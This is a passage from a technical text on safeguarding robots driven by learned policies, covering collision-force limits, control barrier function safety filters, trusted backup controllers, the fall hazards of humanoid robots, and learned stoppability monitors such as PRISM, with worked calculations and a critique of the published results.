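Here v is the speed of impact, m the effective mass of the arm and c the stiffness of the body tissue. With a mass of 6.5 kilograms, one of the two tested, and an illustrative stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre, an impact at 0.25 metres per second produces a force of about 127 newtons. Staying below 140 newtons would require a speed under 0.27 metres per second. Doubling the speed doubles the force, while doubling the mass raises it by only 41%, which is why force limiting depends heavily on a safety-rated speed limit.

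The arm also has to stop pressing after contact. Bricher and Müller set their arm to stop when the external torque on any joint exceeded 20 newton-metres. A person touching the arm 0.8 metres from a joint would stop it by pushing back with 25 newtons, but at 0.1 metres they would need 200 newtons. Joint torque limits therefore protect people less well close to the joint.

Most of the specification's limits are preliminary because they rest on unverified data from older literature. To replace them, Behrens and colleagues tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body. A pendulum struck each place a little harder each time until the volunteer felt slight pain, and a hand-cranked device pressed on it for the pinching tests. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense their muscles beforehand. Pain thresholds differed between men and women in some regions, so anyone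 setting a limit has to state what share of a mixed workforce it protects.

Another study, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, found that pain began below the specification's limits. Very few subjects had even minor bruises after reaching the most pain they could bear. The limits may therefore allow some pain but seem to leave a margin before injury.

Before installation, engineers measure contact forces in the poses and at the speeds the job requires. They often apply the lowest of the resulting speed limits everywhere. A learned policy has no fixed list of poses, so the measurements have to include the worst pose the arm can reach, which may lower the limit further.

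Distance and force limits work well together. Bricher and Müller let a robot arm move at up to 1.6 metres per second while the worker was far away, and slowed it to a speed at which contact was safe when the worker came close. The arm tightened three screws on an engine block while the worker did other jobs there. The best network shortened the cycle by 35% compared with an arm that always moved slowly, and by 15% compared with one slowed by a laser scanner. The experiment involved one person, and Bricher and Müller do not present the system as certified.

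### Correcting commands before a stop is needed

A safety controller only stops an arm that breaks a limit. A *safety filter* helps the policy stay within the limit by slightly changing its commands before they reach the motors. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, whose value h is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For an arm near a person, h can be the distance between them minus the minimum allowed distance.

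The filter requires that

dh/dt ≥ −γ × h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant. With γ = 2 per second and 0.5 metres to spare, the arm may close the gap at up to 1 metre per second. With 0.1 metres to spare, it may approach at only 0.2. The permitted speed falls to zero as the arm nears the boundary, so an arm that always obeys the condition never crosses it.

Many commands may satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the policy's:

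minimise ‖v − v_policy‖² subject to a · v ≥ −γ × h

Here v is the velocity, v_policy is the velocity that the policy asked for, and a (the gradient of h) points in the direction in which h grows fastest. If the policy's command meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the solution as

v = v_policy + (−γh − a · v_policy) × a ÷ ‖a‖²

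Suppose a person stands still to the right of the gripper, h is 0.3 metres and γ is 2. The policy commands 1 metre per second to the right and 0.5 forwards. The arm may approach the person at no more than γh, which is 0.6 metres per second, so the filter reduces the rightward speed to 0.6 and leaves the forward speed unchanged.

If the person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second instead, the arm has to retreat at 1 metre per second to meet the condition. If it cannot reverse that quickly, the optimisation has no solution.

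### A filter built from the robot standard's distance rule

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) derives a barrier function, h, from speed and separation monitoring. h is the smallest distance that would occur between the person and the arm if the arm began an emergency stop now, minus 0.25 metres. The prediction uses the person's measured speed and acceleration, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared. A camera tracks 18 points on the person's body, and the filter applies the condition to each relevant pair of points on the person and the arm.

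They compared three controllers on a Universal Robots UR10e arm that repeated a planned pick-and-place path. The first enforced the classical speed limit, which assumes the person keeps approaching at constant speed. The second used the barrier filter alone and could leave the path to avoid the person. The third could also slow down along the path, but it could not deviate from the path by more than a set amount. The table shows results from 15,000 simulated seconds, with the same recorded human movements for all three controllers.

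| Controller | Laps | Waypoints reached | Average speed as a share of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical speed limit | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Barrier filter | 994 | 62.91% | – |
| Barrier filter with slowing and path limit | 789 | 92.91% | 81% |

The classical rule performed badly because it assumes the person is moving, even when they are standing still. With the paper's numbers, the arm must slow to below 1 metre per second when a person is within 1.48 metres and stop when they are within 0.49 metres. The 994 laps in the second row overstate the arm's performance, since it missed more than a third of its waypoints.

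The path limit reduced the average deviation from 38 to 14 millimetres in simulation, and from 23 to 11 on the real arm. A batch of joint targets from a learned policy also forms a short path, so a filter could slow the arm along it in the same way.

In the real-world test, the arm was sometimes closer to the person than the minimum distance and still approaching, because the person had moved quickly towards it and it could not reverse in time. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger minimum distance to compensate. The filter's mathematical guarantee therefore holds only while the measurements are right and the motors can carry out the filter's commands.

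### Filters for a walking robot

A filter needs to predict how the robot will respond to a command. This is harder for a humanoid, whose walking policy may not follow commands exactly. *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by filtering the velocity command that goes into the walking policy rather than the joint commands that come out, so the filter can treat the policy as a black box.

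They first recorded about six minutes of a Unitree G1 walking with each of two policies. A second neural network learned from these data how far the robot's actual movement differs from the command. The filter uses this network's prediction and requires that

expected next h ≥ α × present h

where α is between 0 and 1. The user chooses an acceptable probability of leaving the safe region within a given number of steps, and the filter calculates α from it.

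In tests, a path planner alone did not keep the robot clear of fixed obstacles. An ordinary barrier filter either let it collide or made it so cautious that it took almost twice as long. With SHIELD, the robot walked past them without contact. Outdoors, it avoided people when an operator steered it straight at them with a joystick.

The guarantee is probabilistic, and the risk adds up over time. If each interval covers ten steps and the filter runs 100 times a second, an hour contains 36,000 intervals. Keeping the hourly risk below one in a million would require a risk below about 3 in 100 billion per interval. Six minutes of walking is too little data to show how large such rare errors are. The proof also covers only one obstacle at a time.

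CBF-RL uses the filter during training instead. The filter corrects unsafe commands in simulation, and the policy loses reward for each correction. The table shows how often simulated robots reached their goal without a collision in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training method | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
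| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

A policy trained with only the filter did worse when the filter was removed than a policy that had never had one, probably because it had come to rely on the corrections. With both methods, the policy learned to avoid most unsafe commands itself. On a real G1, such a policy steered around obstacles without a filter, even when commanded to move toward them, and climbed stairs with 30-centimetre steps.

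The failure rate was still 7.3% without the filter, compared with 1.0% with it. The training is therefore useful alongside a filter, because the filter has to intervene less often, but it is a poor replacement for one.

### A trusted backup and an untrusted controller

Another way to protect people from an unproven policy is the *simplex* arrangement. An untrusted controller runs the robot, and a switch transfers control to a simple, trusted controller before the robot reaches a state in which the trusted controller could no longer keep it safe.

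The switch has to hand over to the backup early enough for the arm to stop before the boundary, even if the policy speeds it up between checks. Suppose the arm moves towards the boundary at 1 metre per second and the backup can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, so the arm needs 20 centimetres to stop. If the switch checks every 20 milliseconds, the policy could accelerate the arm at 5 metres per second squared until the next check. The arm would travel about 2 centimetres in that time and another 24 while braking from its higher speed. The switch therefore has to hand over about 26 centimetres from the boundary, not 20.

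An arm with speed and separation monitoring already works this way. The policy is the untrusted controller, the safety controller is the switch, and the safety-rated stop is the backup. This is easy to build for a fixed arm because the backup only has to stop it.

Both the backup and the switch have to be more trustworthy than the policy. In *SHIELD*, Yang and colleagues point out that a learned backup is as unpredictable as the main policy in situations outside its training. Chen and Nan (2026) built a system with a learned backup in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*. One network estimates the collision risk, and another takes over in an emergency. In simulation, the system cut collisions for a reaching arm from 70% of episodes to none in 100. In a harder task with a wall, the arm still collided in 20 of 150 runs.

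A filter or backup on an ordinary computer has no safety rating, however good its mathematics, because a rating also requires self-checking hardware, controlled software development and a known worst-case reaction time. Parma and colleagues ran their filter in Python on a desktop processor. In 0.0004% of cycles, it failed to find a solution within the 2 milliseconds available, and the arm repeated its previous command. At 500 cycles a second, this happens about seven times an hour. Few of these failures would endanger anyone, but nobody has shown that dangerous ones occur less than once in a million hours, as PL d requires.

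A safety PLC can reliably transmit the network's speed request, but it cannot detect whether the network has missed a person. Bricher and Müller passed their network's requests through a safety PLC because their arm accepted speed changes only from one.

A safety-rated filter is possible in principle. Checking a single condition takes only a few multiplications and a comparison, which a safety controller could perform. The filter would also need a safety-rated measurement of the person's position, and Parma and colleagues report that certified systems for tracking people have begun to appear. Until a filter has a rating, the engineer has to calculate the safety distance as if the filter were absent.

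### Hazards that motion limits miss

These limits largely protect people from injury when a blunt arm strikes them, whatever the policy does, provided that the sensors detect the person and stopping is harmless. They do not make every policy safe, because other injuries depend on what the arm is holding or doing.

No practical speed or force limit makes contact with a knife blade safe. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asked whether a force-limited robot that handles a knife is acceptable. A force of 140 newtons on a blunt surface 14 millimetres square gives a pressure of about 71 newtons per square centimetre. The same force along 2 centimetres of a blade with an edge 0.1 millimetres wide gives 7,000 newtons per square centimetre. A hot workpiece can also burn someone at any speed,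 even with light contact.

The arm can also drop or throw things. If a part slips out of the gripper while moving horizontally at 1 metre per second, 1.2 metres above the floor, it lands about half a metre away and hits the floor at almost 5 metres per second. Stopping the arm has no effect on a part already in the air. ISO 13855 excludes heat, ejected material and falls due to gravity, so its distances give no protection against them.

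The limits also fail if the sensors miss someone. One of Bricher and Müller's networks could not detect people in certain poses. A person may also move faster than the calculation assumes. If someone runs at 3 metres per second, the separation distance needed in the earlier example rises from 0.89 to 1.45 metres.

Stopping a robot midway through some tasks causes harm. If an arm stops while pouring acid, the bottle stays tilted and the acid keeps flowing. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends planning an approved exit for each action, then testing it by withdrawing, at random moments, the robot's permission to act. For the bottle, the exit would be to turn it upright before stopping. That movement needs working motors and a controller that tracks the bottle's position, so getting a safety rating for it is much harder than for cutting the power.

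Engineers have to treat these hazards separately from the arm's motion. They can cover a blade, choose a gripper that holds its load without power, put a screen between the worker and a hot part, or keep dangerous objects out of the robot's reach. These precautions restrict the jobs a general-purpose policy may do near people, even if it can do more.

### The cost of frequent stops

Cautious limits can make a robot almost too slow to be useful. Under the classical speed limit, Parma and colleagues' arm took about six minutes per lap, compared with 19 seconds under their best filter. A factory that loses this much production has a strong incentive to raise the speed limit or shorten the required distance.

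Small changes of this kind can remove the protection unnoticed. If someone enters a stopping time of 0.2 seconds in the earlier example, although the arm needs 0.3, the required distance falls from 0.89 to 0.68 metres and the arm stops less often. A person walking towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second now reaches it while it is still moving at about 0.4 metres per second. As with a wrong gripper length, no self-test detects the error.

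A filter's main value in a factory may be that it reduces the number of stops without changing the safety-rated limits. The operator should record which limit causes each stop. If a limit causes more stops after retraining, the policy needs correcting rather than the limit.

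## Robots that fall when power is cut

The limits on an arm's speed, force and distance all rely on a stop as the last resort, and cutting power can stop a fixed arm. Cutting power to a two-legged robot makes it fall, because it stays upright only while its controller keeps adjusting the joint torques and placing the feet.

Brakes in every joint would not prevent a fall. They would turn the robot into a statue, and a statue in mid-stride topples over.

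### How fast a robot falls

The simplest model of a standing robot is an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a stiff leg that can tip about the foot. Once the weight leans, gravity pulls it further over, and the pull increases with the lean. If the robot starts at rest with a small lean θ₀, the lean after t seconds is

θ(t) = θ₀ × cosh(t × √(g/H))

where H is the height of the centre of mass, g is 9.81 metres per second squared, and cosh is a function that soon grows exponentially. With the centre of mass at 0.9 metres, √(g/H) is 3.3 per second. The table shows what happens to a lean of 2 degrees.

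| Time without control (s) | Lean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2° |
| 0.25 | 2.7° |
| 0.5 | 5.4° |
| 0.75 | 12° |
| 1.0 | 27° |

The model puts all the mass at one point, which exaggerates the speed of the fall. A uniform pole with its centre at the same height would lean 17.5° after a second. But a robot without power may fall sooner than a pole because its knees and hips fold.

A falling humanoid releases a lot of energy. *Beyond the Collision*, a Machine Design article by the technology chief of the safety-equipment maker FORT Robotics, uses the example of a 150-pound (68-kilogram) humanoid. If its centre of mass drops 0.9 metres, the fall releases 68 × 9.81 × 0.9 = 600 joules. The force-limited arm in the earlier example, with an effective mass of 6.5 kilograms moving at 0.25 metres per second, carries 0.2 joules. Force limits designed for arms therefore offer little protection from a falling humanoid.

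A robot that falls limp also falls particularly hard. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several ways of falling, and falling with zero torque was worst on all three measures of damage to the robot. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) found the highest accelerations and joint forces when a Unitree G1 collapsed without torque.

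### Why a sudden stop can make a robot fall

When a walking robot's feet stop, its body keeps moving. Whether it can come to rest depends on its *capture point*, the point on the ground where the robot has to step to stop completely, as the review *Dynamic Walking* (2020) describes it. In the pendulum model,

capture point = x + v × √(H/g)

where x is the position of the centre of mass and v is its speed. At 1 metre per second, the capture point is 30 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass.

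A robot can stop without another step only if the capture point lies within the area its feet support, according to *Instantaneous Capture Input for Balancing the Variable Height Inverted Pendulum* (2021). A robot whose toes reach 12 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass can stop this way from at most 0.4 metres per second. If its joints lock at a higher speed, it pivots over its toes and falls forwards.

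A robot with one foot in the air has to finish its step first. Meanwhile, the capture point moves away from the foot on the ground:

distance after t seconds = present distance × e^(3.3t)

If the capture point is 10 centimetres ahead of the standing foot, it will be 27 centimetres ahead after 0.3 seconds and 37 centimetres ahead after 0.4 seconds. The other foot has to land there, so a small delay makes the step much longer.

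Some states are beyond rescue. Kyriakopoulos, Kumbhar and colleagues (2026), in *Capturability-Aware Footstep Planning in Cluttered Environments*, use a formula for how far ahead the capture point may be at the start of a step if the robot is to stop within N further steps:

d(N) = e^(−3.3T) × (L + d(N − 1)), with d(0) = 0

Here T is the duration of a step and L is the longest step the robot can take. If each step takes 0.4 seconds and covers at most 0.5 metres, the limit is 13 centimetres for one further step and 17 centimetres for two. Beyond 18 centimetres, no number of steps is enough.

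Kyriakopoulos and colleagues built a footstep planner that keeps a robot within such limits and inside an obstacle-free corridor. In simulation, the humanoid Digit slowed down at an unexpectedly closed door and walked in place. The planner's guarantee covers only the simplified pendulum model, and walking in place still requires power and a working controller.

### The fail-passive gap

Machinery safety standards assume that a machine has a fail-passive safe state, but a balancing robot has none while it is on its feet. Ding and other Siemens engineers named this mismatch the *fail-passive gap* in their August 2026 study.

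The gap removes much of the separation between the learned policy and the safety system. The contactors in the tray cell stop the arm regardless of what the policy just did, but on a walking robot, the policy's last few steps determine whether a stop is still possible. If the same policy then has to keep the robot balanced, one fault can both make the stop necessary and cause it to fail.

Builders can use a *fallback controller*, a fixed controller that takes over from the learned policy to bring the robot to a stable, safe state, such as standing still on both feet. This state is called the *minimum-risk condition*. The fallback controller also needs power and working sensors and joints. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) addresses when such a controller can still succeed.

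### The Siemens cell

Ding and colleagues built a conventional safety system around a humanoid to find the limits of the usual methods. The robot, a Unitree G1, walked between two workstations along a conveyor, picking up and putting down a one-inch cube. The conveyor partly enclosed the workspace, which measured about 3 by 1.5 metres, and a light curtain covered the open side.

The curtain and an emergency-stop button sent signals to a safety PLC, which sent its stop command to the robot by radio, using PROFIsafe. Engineers can use established methods to rate all the equipment up to that command, but Ding and colleagues did not calculate a PFHD for their own cell. The PL e result they cite is for Siemens' example of an emergency stop with two contactors.

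The G1 has no contactors in its stopping chain. The soft PLC on the robot's onboard computer received the stop command through a standard industrial interface and signalled the walking controller to stop and stand still. Neither the computer nor the controller has a safety rating. A separate obstacle stop used the robot's laser sensor, but Ding and colleagues left it out of their safety argument because nobody had established its reliability.

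The paper tentatively compares the robot's stop to category 1, but category 2 seems to fit better because the motors stay on afterwards. The usual backup for a category 2 stop is to cut the power, but on the G1 this would cause the fall that the backup is supposed to prevent.

### Checking the reaction time

The table gives the delay at each stage, from a person breaking a beam to the robot standing still.

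| Stage | Basis | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | Data sheet | 11 |
| Safety input | Configuration | 4–10 |
| Safety PLC cycle | Measurement | 15–40 |
| Radio link, normal delay | Measurement | 30–39 |
| Radio link, watchdog limit | Configuration | up to 192 |
| Reception on the robot | Robot's log | 5–20 |
| Robot comes to a standstill | Video | 300–1,000 |

Ding and colleagues state a worst case of about 1.1 seconds. That figure matches the longest normal radio delay:

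11 + 10 + 40 + 39 + 20 + 1,000 = 1,120 milliseconds

But a message may arrive later than 39 milliseconds without triggering the watchdog, so a reliable worst-case estimate has to use the 192-millisecond limit. This raises the total to 1,273 milliseconds.

At 1.6 metres per second, a person walks 2.04 metres in that time. A curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres thick would add 13 centimetres to the required distance. If the curtain runs along a 3-metre side of the cell, no point inside the workspace is 2 metres from it, so the curtain would have to stand outside the workspace. If it runs along a 1.5-metre side, the robot can use only about the farthest metre.

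The robot may also be walking towards the curtain. At 0.5 metres per second, it would advance about 14 centimetres before it began to slow down and another 25 centimetres while slowing at a constant rate. The study's formula gives 89 centimetres instead of 39, because it multiplies the speed by the whole response time, including braking time, and then adds the braking distance again. The extra 50 centimetres errs on the safe side but would take up a lot of room in such a small cell.

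An external safety system can do little to shorten the distance. Even with instant electronics, a one-second stop would require 1.6 metres.

### Twelve stops without a fall

Ding and colleagues tested what happens when the robot loses its safety connection. They switched off the radio access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the access point's wired connection, and stopped the safety PLC, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and did not fall.

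They report that these times match the watchdog limit plus the stopping time, but the match is only approximate, since the watchdog, reception and stop add up to at most 1.21 seconds. Either a stage took longer than its supposed maximum, or the connection continued briefly after the interruption began. Until someone finds out which, the engineer should add a margin to the 1.27-second total.

The trials show that a humanoid can lose its radio link without falling, but there were too few of them to rule out rare falls. With no falls in 12 trials, the chance of a fall could still be as high as 22% per stop, at 95% confidence. If a robot stops once an hour, it must fall less than once in a million stops to stay below the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Showing this by testing, at the same confidence, would take about 3 million stops without a fall.

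All the trials also used a robot with a working balance controller. None tested a software fault in that controller, a failed joint sensor or a dead battery. The results do not include whether the robot had one foot or both on the ground at each interruption, although this affects the stopping time and the risk of falling.

The test plan included people reaching in and emergency stops while the robot walked or handled the cube, but the published results cover only the lost connection. Ding and colleagues left several other measurements for later:

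- the stopping distance at different walking speeds
- the rate of false stops and the share of time the cell can run
- the number of lost messages that the watchdog tolerates

They also note that stopping mid-grasp may leave the cube in an unknown position. This is a bigger problem with a heavy box than with a one-inch cube.

### Ways to protect people from a fall

Builders can keep people out of the robot's reach, lower the robot before cutting power, soften or steer the fall, or use a base that cannot easily fall. The table shows how much of each approach engineers can rate with existing methods.

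| Approach | What existing methods can rate | What remains uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Fence and lower speed | Door interlock, light curtain, stop command | The robot's stop and its balance |
| Controlled stop, then sitting or kneeling | Stop command and final removal of power | The movement down to the floor |
| Damped collapse | The switching that activates the damping | Where the robot lands and how hard it hits |
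| Coordinated safety functions in the drives | Limits on speed, position and torque | Staying upright or falling in a chosen direction |
| Wheeled base that is stable without power | The whole stop, including removal of power | The policy's handling of objects |

A fence is the only one of these that protects people from a two-legged robot without relying on its controller. It has to withstand the impact of a falling robot or stand out of its reach. It also takes up space. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) quotes a manager at Agility Robotics, the maker of Digit, as saying that a warehouse cannot put 10-by-20-foot plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots.

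A lower walking speed brings the capture point closer and makes stopping easier, but it hardly softens a fall. The 68-kilogram humanoid has 34 joules of kinetic energy when walking at 1 metre per second, and falling releases another 600 joules. A robot that falls from standing can therefore hurt someone almost as badly as one that falls while walking.

### Sitting or kneeling before the power goes off

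A robot that is already sitting or kneeling stably can lose power without falling far, so its safe state is close to fail-passive. A standing robot's safe state lasts only as long as its battery, which is 90 minutes of operation on the newest Digit.

Agility Robotics reached this approach in stages, according to its article *Built for the Real World*. The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if communication with the controller failed. Later versions had an onboard safety PLC and could make a controlled stop before losing power, even after a communication failure. The G1 in the Siemens cell also depended on an external controller, but it stayed upright because its own computer made it stand still when messages stopped arriving.

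The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025) reports that the functions of Digit's onboard safety PLC are rated PL d and that its stop is category 1. The PL d rating does not show that Digit will reach the floor safely, because the balance controller has to perform that movement and the rating applies only to the safety PLC's functions.

A category 1 stop ends by removing power, so a humanoid falls if the safety-rated timer runs out while it is still recovering from a stumble. A longer interval gives the robot more time to get down but also prolongs the period in which a faulty controller can do harm.

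Agility's earlier Digit robots worked behind barriers, but Digit 5, introduced in September 2026, is meant to work near people without barriers. It uses AI to detect people, then avoids them, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

The robot has to get down before a person is close enough to be hit if it falls. If getting down takes 2 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres before the robot finishes. At a blind corner, the robot's cameras may not detect the person that early.

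Agility's Digit robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, according to Claims Journal. Even if none had fallen in that time, the true rate could be as high as one fall in about 22,000 hours. At that rate, a hundred robots working 16 hours a day would have about one fall every two weeks. Agility's record is substantial for a humanoid, but it cannot replace a safety rating for the movement itself.

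### Damped collapse

If a robot cannot stay up, its motors can still slow the fall. One method is to short-circuit the motor windings. A turning permanent-magnet motor generates a voltage, which drives a current through the closed circuit, and the current creates a torque that opposes the movement. At moderate speeds, this works like the damping in the watchdog example but needs no speed measurement or calculation.

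If each knee carries a load of 60 newton-metres and the damping constant is 30 newton-metre-seconds per radian, the knees start to fold at 2 radians per second, or a quarter turn in about 0.8 seconds. Damping produces no torque when the joint is still, so it cannot hold the robot up. It also does not stop a robot with straight legs from tipping over like a pole.

The method may conflict with safe torque off (STO). A drive usually makes the short circuit by switching on three of its own transistors, and STO blocks the signals that switch them on. The builder has to specify which function takes priority and what happens if the drive loses its control voltage.

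A learned policy can do more than damping to protect a falling robot. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used two networks on a G1. A small one detects that a fall has become unavoidable, and the second then takes over and controls how the robot lands. This cut peak contact force by 68% and peak joint torque by 78% compared with unprotected falls.

This system is designed to protect the robot, not the people around it. Its training penalised impacts on the head and hands 2,000 times as heavily as impacts on the torso, thighs and elbows, and included no term for bystanders. The robot could therefore protect its head by landing with its torso on someone's foot. The fall detector learned to treat the last 100 milliseconds before impact as falling, and a walking person covers only 16 centimetres in that time.

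In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy*, a policy not trained for falls produced greater contact forces than holding a default pose. Leaving the ordinary walking policy running during a fall may therefore be worse than switching to a much simpler controller.

### Coordinated safety functions in the drives

Synapticon sells a system that combines damping with safety monitoring of the whole robot. According to Synapticon's *POSITRON SAFETY AI*, a safety controller monitors more than 30 joints together, while the drives that keep the robot stable stay powered. After a fault, the robot is supposed to either crouch in a controlled way or fall away from people. Synapticon's *POSITRON Safety AI x NVIDIA Halos* (2026) adds that the system adjusts the damping to the robot's direction, speed and position. These are the vendor's claims, and the release gives no measurements of actual falls.

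Synapticon's publications differ on what is certified. *ACTILINK-JD featuring POSITRON Safety AI*, its entry for an industry award, describes the guided fall as certified to PL e. The product page's list of certified items doesn't include damping or guided falling. It covers only the safety controller's hardware and five drive functions: safe torque off, safe brake control, safely limited speed, safely limited torque and safe operating stop.

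None of the certified functions guarantees that a motor will produce the torque needed to keep the robot balanced. Falling away from people also requires detecting where they are, and the system's human detection was still being certified.

The design addresses an omission in the usual distance calculation, which covers the robot's movement but not its fall. Synapticon's *Advanced Functional Safety for Humanoid Robots* adds a term for the *fall zone*, the area a falling robot can hit. The company has proposed this term for ISO 25785-1, a standard in development for robots that balance. For a robot about 1.3 metres tall, like the G1, the term would be at least 1.3 metres. Adding that to the 2.04 metres from the Siemens cell gives more than 3.3 metres, which is longer than the cell.

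### A base that stands without power

A robot on a wide wheeled base does not need to balance, so when the power goes off, spring-applied brakes can hold its wheels and joints, as on a fixed arm. Robots that balance on two wheels lack this advantage. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and a bigger safety risk near people than similar robots on wheels.

A wheeled robot can still tip forwards if it brakes too hard. Its highest safe deceleration is

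a = g × b ÷ H

where b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front edge of the wheelbase. With b at 0.3 metres and the centre of mass at 0.9 metres, the limit is 3.3 metres per second squared. The robot can then stop from 1 metre per second in 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres. If it holds a heavy box at arm's length and this moves the centre of mass forwards by 10 centimetres, the limit falls to 2.2.

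A learned policy might hold the box that way at any moment, so the engineer has to set the braking for the worst pose and load. A heavy battery low in the base raises the braking limit. The engineer can do all of this before the robot is switched on, and the result does not depend on the policy keeping the robot balanced. A wheeled robot cannot climb stairs or step over a pipe, but on a level factory floor that may matter much less than the difficulty of certifying legs.

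## Learned stopping controllers and monitors

A legged robot has to rely on a fallback controller to bring it to a balanced standstill, and no controller can do this from every position. The capture point gives a rough estimate of when it is too late to stop the robot without a fall, but its pendulum model leaves out the arms, the grip of the feet and nearby obstacles. In 2026, several research groups trained neural networks to predict this for a whole robot.

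### Which states a robot can stop from

The *stoppability* of a state is the probability that a fixed fallback controller, taking over in that state, reaches the minimum-risk condition without a fall or a collision. The state includes the robot's joint angles, speeds and lean, and its position relative to obstacles. Stoppability also depends on the controller, because a better one can bring the robot to a safe stop from more states.

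To use this number, an engineer chooses a threshold α and treats a state as stoppable if

stoppability ≥ α

A threshold of 0.95 accepts states from which one stop in 20 fails. A robot that stops once an hour would need a threshold of 0.999999 to stay below the PL d limit. Simulation cannot easily establish such a high value for each state. If 100 simulated stops from one state all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

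A *stoppability monitor* is a network that estimates, while the robot works, the probability that a stop would succeed. When a person presses the stop button, the estimate indicates whether that stop is likely to work. The monitor can also start a stop itself, before the robot reaches a state where it can no longer stop.

### How PRISM finds the boundary

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens built a monitor of this kind with a method called PRISM, which they published in March 2026 in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*. Their robot was a Unitree G1 that took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another place and released it. PRISM works in five steps:

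1. **Record.** The team recorded 40 runs of the real robot. The surroundings were virtual and the operators saw them through a headset, so the robot could not hit anything real.
2. **Replay.** A simulator starts from one of the recorded states, and the fallback controller takes over. It tries to bring the robot to an upright stance with both arms in a default position.
3. **Label.** The state counts as safe if the robot reaches that stance, and as unsafe if it falls or collides with something.
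4. **Train.** A network learns to predict the label from the state.
5. **Refine.** The team measures the network's errors on a separate set of labelled states. It then labels new runs densely where the errors are large and sparsely elsewhere, and retrains the network.

The last step saves effort because most states are easy. A robot standing upright in open space can stop, and another thousand examples of this would improve the network very little. Its errors are mostly near the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

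PRISM's simulation tests started with three runs and added three more in each round. The table compares the result after 17 rounds with networks trained on evenly spaced states.

| Training data | Labelled states | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 54 runs | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Evenly spaced, 30 runs | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Evenly spaced, 54 runs | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |

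PRISM needed about 40% fewer labels than even spacing over the same 54 runs, but it was slightly less accurate. Its advantage over the 30-run network may come partly from using data from more runs.

About 27% of the states in PRISM's training data were unsafe. In 1,000 states with that mix, the monitor would miss 33 of the 274 unsafe ones and raise 41 false alarms. About one in 22 of the states it classified as safe would be unsafe.

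### Most failures were collisions

The fallback controller has no information about the robot's surroundings, so it can swing an arm into the conveyor when it returns the arms to their default position. PRISM reports that its unsafe labels typically come from stops in which the legs stay still and the upper body hits something. The accuracy figures therefore reflect performance on arm collisions more than on falls.

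The predicted risk was highest while the robot picked up or put down the object, so a monitor that stopped the robot before every unsafe state might prevent it from reaching the object at all. A fallback controller that pulls the arm clear of the conveyor before stopping would be better. The team proposes using the failures it finds to improve the controller in this way, or adding a second controller that steers the robot back to a state where it can stop safely.

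### Results on the real robot and on a grippier floor

On five unseen runs of the real G1, the PRISM monitor correctly classified 94.1% of unsafe states but only 70.0% of safe ones. A network trained on evenly spaced states from the same number of runs correctly classified 93.3% and 77.3%. PRISM used 40% fewer labels than this network.

The labels for these runs seem to have come from simulated stops that started from the recorded states. If so, the test shows how well the monitor predicts the simulator's outcome from real sensor readings, not how often the real robot would have fallen. Connecting the monitor to the robot's switching logic was also left for later work, so the monitor has not yet been used to decide when to stop the robot.

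Raising the simulated floor's friction cut the monitor's recognition of unsafe states from 88.8% to 74.7%, while changing the damping or control strength of the joints hardly affected it. According to the team, the robot's feet normally slip a little during a hard stop, which absorbs some of the movement, but on a grippier floor the feet hold and the robot tips over their edges.

Higher friction also raised the share of unsafe states from 30.5% to 36.8%. As a result of both changes, unsafe states that the monitor classified as safe rose from 3.4% to 9.3% of all states. A new rubber mat could therefore make a monitor less reliable even if the robot stays the same.

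### Does 99% detection satisfy SIL 2?

The PRISM team argues that its monitor can meet the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2 because, with a suitable threshold, it recognises more than 99% of unsafe states. The table shows the simulation results behind this claim.

| Threshold α | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.38% | 62.05% |
| 0.49 | 98.44% | 78.56% |
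| 0.51 | 96.46% | 88.32% |
| 0.53 | 94.05% | 93.58% |
| 0.55 | 89.14% | 96.82% |
| 0.57 | 81.52% | 98.86% |

In this table, raising α makes the monitor miss more unsafe states. Raising α should make the monitor more cautious if α is the lowest acceptable chance of a successful stop, as in the definition of stoppability. The team probably applied the threshold to the predicted chance of failure instead. An engineer who followed the definition and raised α to be careful would get a less safe monitor.

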